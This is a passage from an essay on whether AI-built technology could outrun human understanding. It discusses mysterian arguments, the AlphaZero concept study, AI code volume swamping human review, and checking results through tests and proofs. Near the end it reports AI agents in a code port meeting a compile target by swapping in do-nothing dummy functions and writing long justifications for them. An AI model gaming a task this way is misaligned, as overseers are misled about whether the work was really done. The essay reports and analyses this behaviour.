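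Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument gives little support to the forecast about technology. A refrigerator is an ideal subject for CALM thinking because its valve, coils and compressor interact according to laws. A superhuman weapon would presumably also consist of physical parts that interact lawfully. Thompson's circuit was hard to divide into parts with separate jobs, but the researchers who studied it had no reason to think its transistors broke any physical law. The exception would be a device built to produce conscious experience. People might build one and even confirm that it worked, but on McGinn's view they would never know why it worked.

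The comparison with animals is more general. Each step from goldfish to dog to chimpanzee to human brought new things within reach, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the last step had brought everything. Boudry and colleagues suggest why it might not be a coincidence. Unlike the adding machines that came before it, a computer can compute anything computable if it has enough time and memory. Human thought, with language and mathematics, may differ from a chimpanzee's in the same way. They offer this only as a possibility, and nobody has shown that it is true. The claim about computers rests on a theorem, and there is no equivalent theorem about what humans can explain.

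### Counting states and proving theorems

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to prove that human understanding has a ceiling. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) repeats one of his earlier arguments, which uses the pigeonhole principle: if there are more letters than pigeonholes, at least two letters must share a hole. Suppose a human mind has *m* possible states and a larger mind has *n*, with *n* > *m*. However we match the larger mind's states to human ones, at least two of them must share a human state. So a person cannot have a different thought for every thought the larger mind could have. Yampolskiy concludes that no human could fully understand the larger mind.

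The mathematics is right, but a person can understand a thing without having a separate thought for each of its states. An odometer with *k* wheels can show 10*ᵏ* readings. With enough wheels, it has more readings than any human brain has states, yet a child who has seen one wheel carry over to the next understands how it works. The argument also applies to minds, and a device that a mind invents may be far simpler than the mind.

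Yampolskiy's argument from compression is better. He says that a useful explanation of an AI's decision must be simpler than a copy of the whole system, but must leave out nothing that affected the decision. There are 2*ⁿ* strings of *n* bits, and only 2*ⁿ* − 1 shorter strings to replace them with:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2*ⁿ*⁻¹ = 2*ⁿ* − 1

No method can shorten every string without losing information, and fewer than 1 string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. If a decision depends on its data and weights in a similarly patternless way, no explanation of it can be both exact and short. Yampolskiy gives the example of a network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation could cite only the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

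This shows that some things have no short exact description, but not that any useful technology is among them. Strings picked at random can rarely be compressed, but engineers don't pick devices at random. Yampolskiy also requires explanations to be 100 per cent accurate, a standard nobody applies to an explanation of a refrigerator. Someone who knows that the mortgage would have been approved if the debt had been smaller has some explanatory understanding of the refusal, even if she can't list all hundred contributions to the decision.

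He has a point when he argues that an AI that made only explainable decisions would sometimes have to pass over the best one. Krenn's group had to give up half the sensitivity of one detector to get a version they could explain. If the best designs usually lose their advantage when people simplify them, there will be a lot of demand for designs that nobody can explain.

Yampolskiy's other evidence is weaker. He suggests that people couldn't understand any concept that required an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ scores rank people against one another. The usual scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average, and a normal distribution would put fewer than one person in 10²³ there. Nobody has reached 250 because of how psychologists built the scale, so the lack of such scores isn't evidence of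 a limit on which concepts people can learn.

He also points out that simple machines can't recognise some patterns that more complex ones can. For example, a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't check whether deeply nested brackets are properly paired, because it can only count up to a fixed limit. A person counting in their head would eventually lose track too. But with pencil and paper, they can keep a running count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, and so check brackets nested to any depth.

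The most formal result Yampolskiy cites is the Comprehensibility Theorem of the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth. Charlesworth asked whether people could understand software with full human-level intelligence, if such software can exist. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, Charlesworth says the theorem implies that no agent, natural or artificial, can satisfy "a rigorous and deductive interpretation of the self-comprehensibility challenge". He adds that this holds even for agents that make mistakes.

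Two conditions in that sentence limit what it implies about technology. "Deductive" comprehension means proving facts about something, whereas engineers understand refrigerators largely through experiments and approximations. "Self-comprehensibility" refers to an agent comprehending itself. An outsider may do better, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced how Claude adds. The theorem also applies equally to machines and people, so it can't show that an AI would understand a device that people couldn't.

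### Tools, colleagues and a four-dimensional cube

Boudry and colleagues think the mysterians are wrong to focus on what a single unaided brain can understand. Such a brain may well be unable to understand the climate, but no climate scientist works with an unaided brain. People can't see ultraviolet light either, so they built instruments that turn it into something they can see. Writing, mathematics, computers and other people similarly extend what a person can think. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of how the Higgs boson was discovered, but the community of physicists does.

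They also distinguish two kinds of closure that they accuse McGinn and Chomsky of confusing. People suffer from representational closure if they can't form an accurate theory of something, and from imaginative closure if they have the theory but can't grasp it intuitively. For example, nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, as they can picture a cube, but mathematicians can work out its properties. Each corner has four coordinates, each 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 corners. An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one coordinate. There are 4 ways to choose that coordinate and 2³ = 8 ways to set the other three, so a tesseract has 4 × 8 = 32 edges.

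A person who understands why an n-dimensional cube has n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges can calculate that a five-dimensional cube has 5 × 2⁴ = 80. That is explanatory understanding, and it does not require a mental picture. So people might be able to explain a device that they could never picture.

Quantum mechanics is a harder case. Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it, though physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions. Boudry and colleagues observe that beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while experts often know what sort of answer to expect before they calculate it. Physicists learn to do this partly by using metaphors, and then building further metaphors on them. Ernest Rutherford pictured the atom as a small solar system, and Newton had explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain top. Teachers tell students where the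 solar-system picture goes wrong only after it has helped them begin to understand the atom.

To show how easily one can underestimate this process, Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens observe that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but humans now understand curved space-time.

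If understanding does have a limit, they expect each advance to take more effort than the last, with no point at which progress has to stop. They admit that eventually no one may be able to understand some theories, and that they can't rule out an abrupt end to inquiry. But they put the burden of proof on the mysterians, who would have to show that no possible combination of tools, including those not yet invented, could bring people any closer to a solution. McGinn would also have to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that human minds can't understand it, which is hard to reconcile with his view that it is closed to them.

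I think this succeeds against McGinn's confidence and his use of bewilderment as evidence. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "impossible" can mean either that someone has a mathematical proof from stated assumptions or just "I can't see any way to do that." McGinn's claim is of the second kind. But the lack of a proof that there is a ceiling doesn't show that there isn't one, since the aliens who were wrong about us would have been right about chimpanzees.

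The claim that people can understand anything with the right tools also needs a limit on which tools count. If they can include an AI that understands the device and does all the thinking about it, the claim becomes empty, because nothing could count against it. The person must still be able to answer some questions about the device herself.

### Whether minds go much higher

The forecast also assumes that minds well above the human level can exist. In Foresight Institute's *The Black Box Fallacy*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall doubts this. He complains that people draw a line from cockroaches through humans and call the far end superintelligence, much as medieval thinkers ranked beasts, men, angels and God. He thinks this explains nothing, because nobody says how a superintelligent mind would work.

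Hall expects a community of human-level minds with different specialities to do as well as one enormous mind on most hard problems. He asks whether two brains' worth of resources is better used for one big brain or two small ones. Intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, birds and primates, without producing a superintelligence in any of them. He guesses that the number of minds will be inversely proportional to their size, so that minds ten times as large would be a tenth as common, and that the range won't extend very far above us.

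Hall begins with Feynman's story about counting. Feynman could count seconds in his head while reading but not while talking. His friend John Tukey could count while talking but not while reading, because he counted by watching a tape of numbers go by in his mind. Hall takes this to show that people who use the same words may think quite differently, and that progress depends on this variety. The story also offers some hope that people can explain their ways of thinking to each other, since each man understood the other's method once he heard it described.

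If Hall is right, the inventors of future technology will be large groups of minds roughly like ours, perhaps running faster, and people should be able to understand any part of their work that one member of the group understands. But he supports this view mainly with biology, and a data centre doesn't have to feed and carry a brain as an animal does. Hall also allows that the best size for a mind may change with new materials. His view is a reasonable guess about which minds would be common, but a few very large ones would be enough to produce technology that humans cannot understand.

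### Missing knowledge and missing capacity

People often take an example from Yudkowsky as evidence of a ceiling. Suppose someone sent the design for an air conditioner back to the Middle Ages, with instructions detailed enough for a craftsman to build it. The craftsman would still be surprised when cold air came out, because nobody at the time knew that compressing a gas heats it and letting it expand cools it. He could inspect every part of the design and not see what it was for.

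The example makes a good case that a more knowledgeable opponent can surprise you even if you see its plans. But the craftsman, like the natural philosopher of 1600 faced with a refrigerator, lacked only knowledge that lessons could have supplied, so the example doesn't show that he lacked the capacity to understand the air conditioner.

Teaching can supply missing knowledge but not missing capacity, so in principle we can tell the two apart by trying to teach. But a lesson can also fail because the pupil needs a better teacher, more time or some other piece of knowledge first. Yampolskiy says it would probably be easier for a scientist to explain quantum physics to a severely disadvantaged four-year-old than for a superintelligence to explain some of its decisions to the cleverest adult. He may be right, but he assumes a gap in capacity without showing that one exists.

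### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Nobody has a superintelligence to learn from, but chess programs have been better than people for decades. AlphaZero is a particularly suitable example because it learned without seeing any human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns inside its network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't.

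They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. (With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61 per cent against the weaker.) For each position they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a list of numbers **v**, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that would tell the lines apart:

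minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here **z**ₜ⁺ is the network's activation at step *t* of the preferred line, **z**ₜ⁻ is its activation at the same step of a rejected line, and ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of **v**. Each **v** that satisfies the conditions is a candidate concept, something more present in AlphaZero's preferred line than in the rejected lines. The method can miss any concept that the network doesn't represent in this linear way.

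The researchers then filtered the candidates, first by whether they were teachable. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested that student on new ones. The student had to be the latest version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20 per cent of moves, and this requirement removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Some of these may have been so easy that even early versions already knew them, so not all of them were necessarily unteachable. A second filter kept only concepts that the researchers could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

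Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
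| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. With eight rises, three ties and two falls adding up to 11 extra puzzles, it should be at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be more than luck, but less clearly so.

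A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group of grandmasters. When the researchers taught the concepts to a network, they also trained a copy on randomly chosen positions, and it improved much less. But no grandmasters studied random positions or simply tried a second batch of puzzles. The champions may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have learned that the answers in this study tended to be strange moves and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think players at that level already look for such moves. They call the result a proof of concept.

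One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to a square where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The only difference was that Black's pawn had moved, which slightly exposed Black's king. A few moves later, White could therefore give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would have lost.

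That is an explanation in the full sense, since it shows what would have happened if the pawn hadn't moved, and people could follow it once they saw the moves. The concept itself was harder to explain, because AlphaZero's network had grouped this puzzle with another in which White's plan looked quite different, and the researchers admitted that it wasn't clear what exactly the two had in common. The grandmaster who studied that concept improved from 0 to 2 out of 4, so he or she may have learned something that nobody could put into words.

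The study is good evidence that humans can learn some of what a superhuman machine knows, even when no human taught it to the machine. One well-taught concept would be enough to support that claim. The study can't show that humans can learn everything the machine knows, since a concept that no human could ever acquire might well have been filtered out before a grandmaster saw it. If one had got through, the score wouldn't have improved. Five scores didn't improve, but each followed a lesson of only four examples without any reasons given, and we can't tell from the scores whether forty examples and a good teacher would have made the difference.

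## Technologies too large or too fast to follow, and checking without understanding

A technology can be beyond understanding in practice because its description is too long for anyone to read, or because it changes faster than people can follow. This can happen even if it contains nothing as strange as AlphaZero's concepts and a competent engineer could understand any given page of the description. People already live with a mild version of this, because many ordinary products are too complicated for one person to understand in full.

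### No one knows how to make a pencil

In 1958 Leonard Read, the head of an American free-market foundation, published an essay narrated by a pencil. Its best-known claim is that no single person on Earth knows how to make one. The pencil's wood came from cedars in California and Oregon, and its graphite from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. Chemists made the eraser by treating rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies with sulphur chloride. Each of these trades needed tools, ships and food from other trades, so the list of people involved has no clear end.

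Read was arguing against central planning, but his example also shows how people can divide understanding among themselves. Each step has someone who can explain it. The person who mixes the graphite with clay knows that more clay makes a harder pencil, and doesn't need to know how to fell a cedar.

A modern processor is a more demanding case. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, announced in 2024, have 208 billion transistors. Someone who inspected one transistor a second would need about 6,600 years to see them all. Engineers manage by dividing the chip into blocks. Each block has an owner, a person or team who is responsible for it and can explain it. Each also has an interface, a description of what the block takes in and gives back. For example, the owner of the multiplication block promises that it will return the product of two numbers within a set number of clock cycles, and the other teams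 can rely on that without knowing how the block multiplies.

An interface hides details on purpose, and sometimes one of those details matters. In January 2018 researchers disclosed two weaknesses, Spectre and Meltdown, that had been present in many processors for years. To save time, a processor works ahead on instructions it may not need, and discards the results if it doesn't need them. The discarded work still leaves some data in the chip's fastest memory, although the interface describes it as having no effect. A malicious program could work out secrets such as passwords by timing how quickly data came back. Each block worked as described, so to find the problem, someone had to understand several blocks and how they affected one another.

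There may be nobody responsible for a part that an AI wrote. Companies already face a milder form of this problem when an engineer retires and leaves behind code that no colleague has read. That engineer presumably understood the code, whereas no human has ever understood code that an AI wrote and nobody studied. The product works just as well without anyone understanding the part, until that part fails or someone has to change it.

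Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AI companies are heading this way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. When Claude "leads" research at Anthropic, a person still supervises, corrects and approves the work, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do this without understanding it. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he would "barely look at raw code anymore".

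They propose a kind of oral exam. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from an AI. They could divide the explaining among themselves, as long as someone understood each important aspect. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it. This is close to the standard of shared understanding that the pencil and the processor meet. The one large exception is that nobody would have to explain the root causes of a trained model's behaviour any better than the rest of the industry can. This exception seems unavoidable, since everyone would fail without it.

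### Long designs with short explanations

Size alone doesn't make a design hard to understand. The engineer in the earlier example, who lays out metal on a grid of 25 by 25 cells, could choose a checkerboard, which she can describe in a few words: metal goes wherever the row number plus the column number is even. She could also choose a layout that looks like a random blotch, and the only way to describe it may be to list all 625 cells. If both grids grow to a million cells, the checkerboard's description stays the same length, while the blotch's grows to a million entries.

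Computer scientists measure this with Kolmogorov complexity:

*K*(*x*) = the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*

A checkerboard has a very small *K* for its size, while a typical random pattern has a *K* about as large as the pattern itself. A processor is much closer to the checkerboard than one might expect from its 208 billion transistors, because engineers design one memory cell and copy it many millions of times.

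People can grasp a long design that has a short explanation and work out the details as they need them. If a design has no description shorter than itself, they can only read it from beginning to end. Yampolskiy points out that engineers could in principle convert any neural network into a gigantic tree of "if" statements. A person could read every statement and still not understand the network. He also notes that some explanations may be too long for anyone to read in full.

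A short description of a design doesn't always explain why it works. A computer search that starts from the same random numbers will produce the same design every time, so "run this program from this starting point" describes the design exactly without giving the reason it works. Yampolskiy quotes a similar warning from José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues that Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information something contains, not how hard it is to understand.

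Proving that a design has no short explanation is also usually impossible, because no program can calculate *K* for every string. A pattern that looks like noise may follow a simple rule that nobody has spotted, so failing to find a short explanation doesn't prove that there is none.

Computer scientists have suggested using the time people take to inspect a program as a cruder measure of how hard it is to understand. By that measure, AI systems can now write software much faster than people can understand it.

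### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a tool for running programs written in JavaScript. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in a year, in a language called Zig. Zig requires programmers to manage the computer's memory by hand, and small mistakes kept making Bun crash or waste memory. Another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. But by 2026 Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought translating it into Rust would take three engineers about a year.

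*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that AI agents translated Bun's code into Rust in 11 days in May. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong and find out why. Sumner spent about three hours beforehand working out rules for the translation with Claude. After that he mostly watched for problems and changed the agents' instructions when he saw one.

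Suppose a careful reader gets through 200 lines of code an hour. That figure is an assumption, but it makes the scale of the job clear:

| What there is to read | Lines | Hours | Forty-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Zig original | 535,496 | 2,677 | 67 |
| The Rust code in July 2026 | about 780,000 | 3,900 | 98 |
| All lines added by the port | 1,009,272 | 5,046 | 126 |

Someone reading twice as fast would still need 33 weeks for the original alone. About 30 people reading eight hours a day could have covered that many lines in the 11 days, but they would have needed more time to tell one another what they had read. Keeping up with the agents at their fastest would have taken 390 readers.

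Sumner is not neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But the new version is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of Anthropic's tool Claude Code, and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices.

The Bun case shows how fast AI can write software, but not that the software is strange. People wrote the original Zig code, and Sumner says that anyone who understands it also understands the Rust version. The Bun team could explain the million new lines briefly, as their old program translated according to a set of rules. Sumner checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences, and compared a lot of the old and new code himself.

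Nineteen new faults still got through, and Sumner says most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but does different things. In Zig, for example, an instruction to check that something is true always runs the code inside the check. The similar-looking Rust instruction is removed from the version that goes to users, along with the code inside it. One such check contained a step that added a file to a list, so the step worked while developers were testing but was missing for users. The short explanation of the port was true almost everywhere, but people had to look closely at the code to find the exceptions.

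### Twice the work for each reviewer

Most companies don't translate a whole program in a fortnight, but their reviewers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before the changes go into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

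The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused. He and colleagues' main estimate of its effect is a 1.46-fold increase. They found little sign that developers were splitting up their work to reach the target, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

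Human review didn't keep pace with the company's output. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which human reviewers left a written comment fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent.

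A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to understand the change, since good code may need no comment. Quality didn't obviously suffer, as the share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and doesn't show how easy the code will be to maintain. A product could keep working while fewer and fewer people can explain it, and these figures are consistent with that.

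Studies of other projects suggest the same. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers said they used AI to understand changes or guide their review. This may help a good deal if the AI explains the code well. But the survey did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the problem of volume, and interviews suggested that developers turned to AI because they already had too much to review.

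People may also lose the skill of reading code. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts couldn't understand, which seems right on the evidence so far.

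### Finding an answer and checking it

People who can't follow how a thing works can still check whether it works, and checking is sometimes very much easier. Suppose someone asks which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,051. A simple method is to try dividing by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, which is 83, gives 97 exactly. To check the answer takes one multiplication:

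83 × 97 = 8,051

Factoring a number takes more work than checking the factors, and the gap widens quickly as the number grows. In 2020 researchers found the two prime factors of a 250-digit number called RSA-250. The work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Any laptop can check the result by multiplying the two factors, which takes a tiny fraction of a second.

Someone who multiplies the factors to check them doesn't need to know how anyone found them. They could have come from a new theory, a lucky guess or a machine that nobody understands, and the check would be just as good. So checking an answer can be far easier than finding it or explaining how it was found.

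But most of what people want to know about a device isn't like this. People can find out in an afternoon whether a new refrigerator gets cold, but not whether it will still work in 20 years. If an AI designed a weapon, the weapon's owners could fire it at a target and see what happened, but it would be much harder to check that it would never go off by accident.

### Tests and trials

The most common check is to try the technology out. Before Sumner accepted the Rust version of Bun, it had to pass all of the old version's tests, which came to 1,386,826 checks on one kind of Linux computer. Developers had written those tests in a third language, so the tests worked equally well on both versions. Passing them is strong evidence that Bun still did what its users wanted, and people could get that evidence without understanding the Rust code.

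Tests provide little evidence about conditions that nobody tried. Thompson's circuit, for example, began to fail when he opened the laboratory windows. In the new Bun, an agent left a temporary value in the code that lowered the number of long file names the program could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. The program passed every test, but some users' projects later exceeded the limit.

Testing every case is rarely possible. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. Five entries were missing from a table inside the chip. The fault affected roughly one in nine billion random divisions, so Intel's testing missed it, and it cost the company 475 million dollars.

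Doctors test treatments statistically because patients differ and many recover anyway. In the ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, doctors randomly gave either aspirin or a dummy pill to about 17,000 people who had probably just had a heart attack. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 people on aspirin had died of a heart attack, stroke or similar cause (9.4 per cent), compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on the dummy pill (11.8 per cent). The difference is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Doctors can make this comparison without knowing what aspirin does in the body.

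A trial may miss rare effects, though. If a side effect affects a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a trial of 3,000 people in which nobody has the side effect can't rule out that it affects one person in a thousand. Trial results are also most reliable for people like those who took part. Doctors gave aspirin to children for about 80 years before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that can follow flu or chickenpox.

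Jeannot writes that people trust a chess engine's move because the engine wins, not because they understand it. A long record of wins is a kind of trial, and it is a good reason for trust if the next game is like the earlier ones and losing wouldn't be a catastrophe.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof can cover every case at once. Each line of a formal proof must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof without understanding what it is about. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements, which a computer checked. In 2005 Georges Gonthier rewrote the whole argument so that a proof-checking program could verify it. Mathematicians understand the strategy but still know of no proof short enough to check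 by hand.

OpenAI has since provided a much larger case, in mathematics rather than technology, that shows what happens when results arrive faster than experts can absorb them. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, after giving the model about 4,000 problems. On average, a result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Gaps in a Lean proof are marked with the word "sorry", so readers can search for them. Quartz (2026) reported that there were no sorries in the ten earlier results OpenAI published in August.

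Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results in the October batch have a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised 14 more. One of the three contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it.

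Mathematicians outside OpenAI began looking at the manuscripts within days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group describes publication as the start of a process and says that people still need time to understand the work.

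Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand OpenAI's AI-generated paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some errors, perhaps serious, among those without Lean proofs.

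None of this suggests mathematics beyond human understanding in principle. Experts can also fail to understand a manuscript because it is badly written, and these had been public for less than two months. But if a specialist needed a week to understand each one, the remaining 719 would take about 14 working years, and OpenAI could publish another batch long before then. In the meantime, mathematicians can know from a theorem's Lean proof that it is true without knowing why.

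Lean checks only the proof, not whether the result is new or important. It also can't confirm OpenAI's claim, repeated in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advises people to treat that claim as unverified until they can try the model themselves. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions, and that some doubt whether the solutions are clear enough to build on.

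### Wrong specifications and repairs

A proof about a device shows only that it meets its specification, which is a statement of what it should do. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts lists, and proves that whatever it returns is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification. She should also have required it to return the same items that went in. Similarly, a computer can verify a Lean proof of a statement that isn't quite the theorem people had in mind.

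Something like this happened during the Bun port. Sumner told the agents to get all the code to compile, which means translating it into a form a computer can run. Some of them did this by replacing the troublesome functions with dummies that did nothing, and they began writing suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

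Checks are also a poor guide to repair. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but often not where, and a failed proof may mean that the theorem is false or that one step needs fixing. One answer is to let AI do the repairs. The Bun team now has a program that continuously tests parts of Bun with strange inputs. When it finds a fault, Claude proposes a fix and a person reviews it. People may be able to maintain technology this way for a long time without understanding much of it, which would avoid the problem that worries Mokyr, that progress stalls when nobody knows why a technique works. But the repairs would be only as reliable as the checks, and somebody would still have to know what to check for.

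Refrigerants show why it can be difficult to check a technology without understanding it. In 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated a new refrigerant by inhaling it and blowing out a candle with it, which proved that it was neither very poisonous nor flammable. Earlier refrigerants had those faults, and the new compound and its relatives, the chlorofluorocarbons, passed every test anyone thought to run. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would release chlorine that would destroy the ozone protecting life from ultraviolet light. No test of a refrigerator, however long, would have revealed this. Molina and Rowland found it because they understood the chemistry, and manufacturers could use their explanation to look for replacements that contained no chlorine or broke down before reaching the stratosphere.
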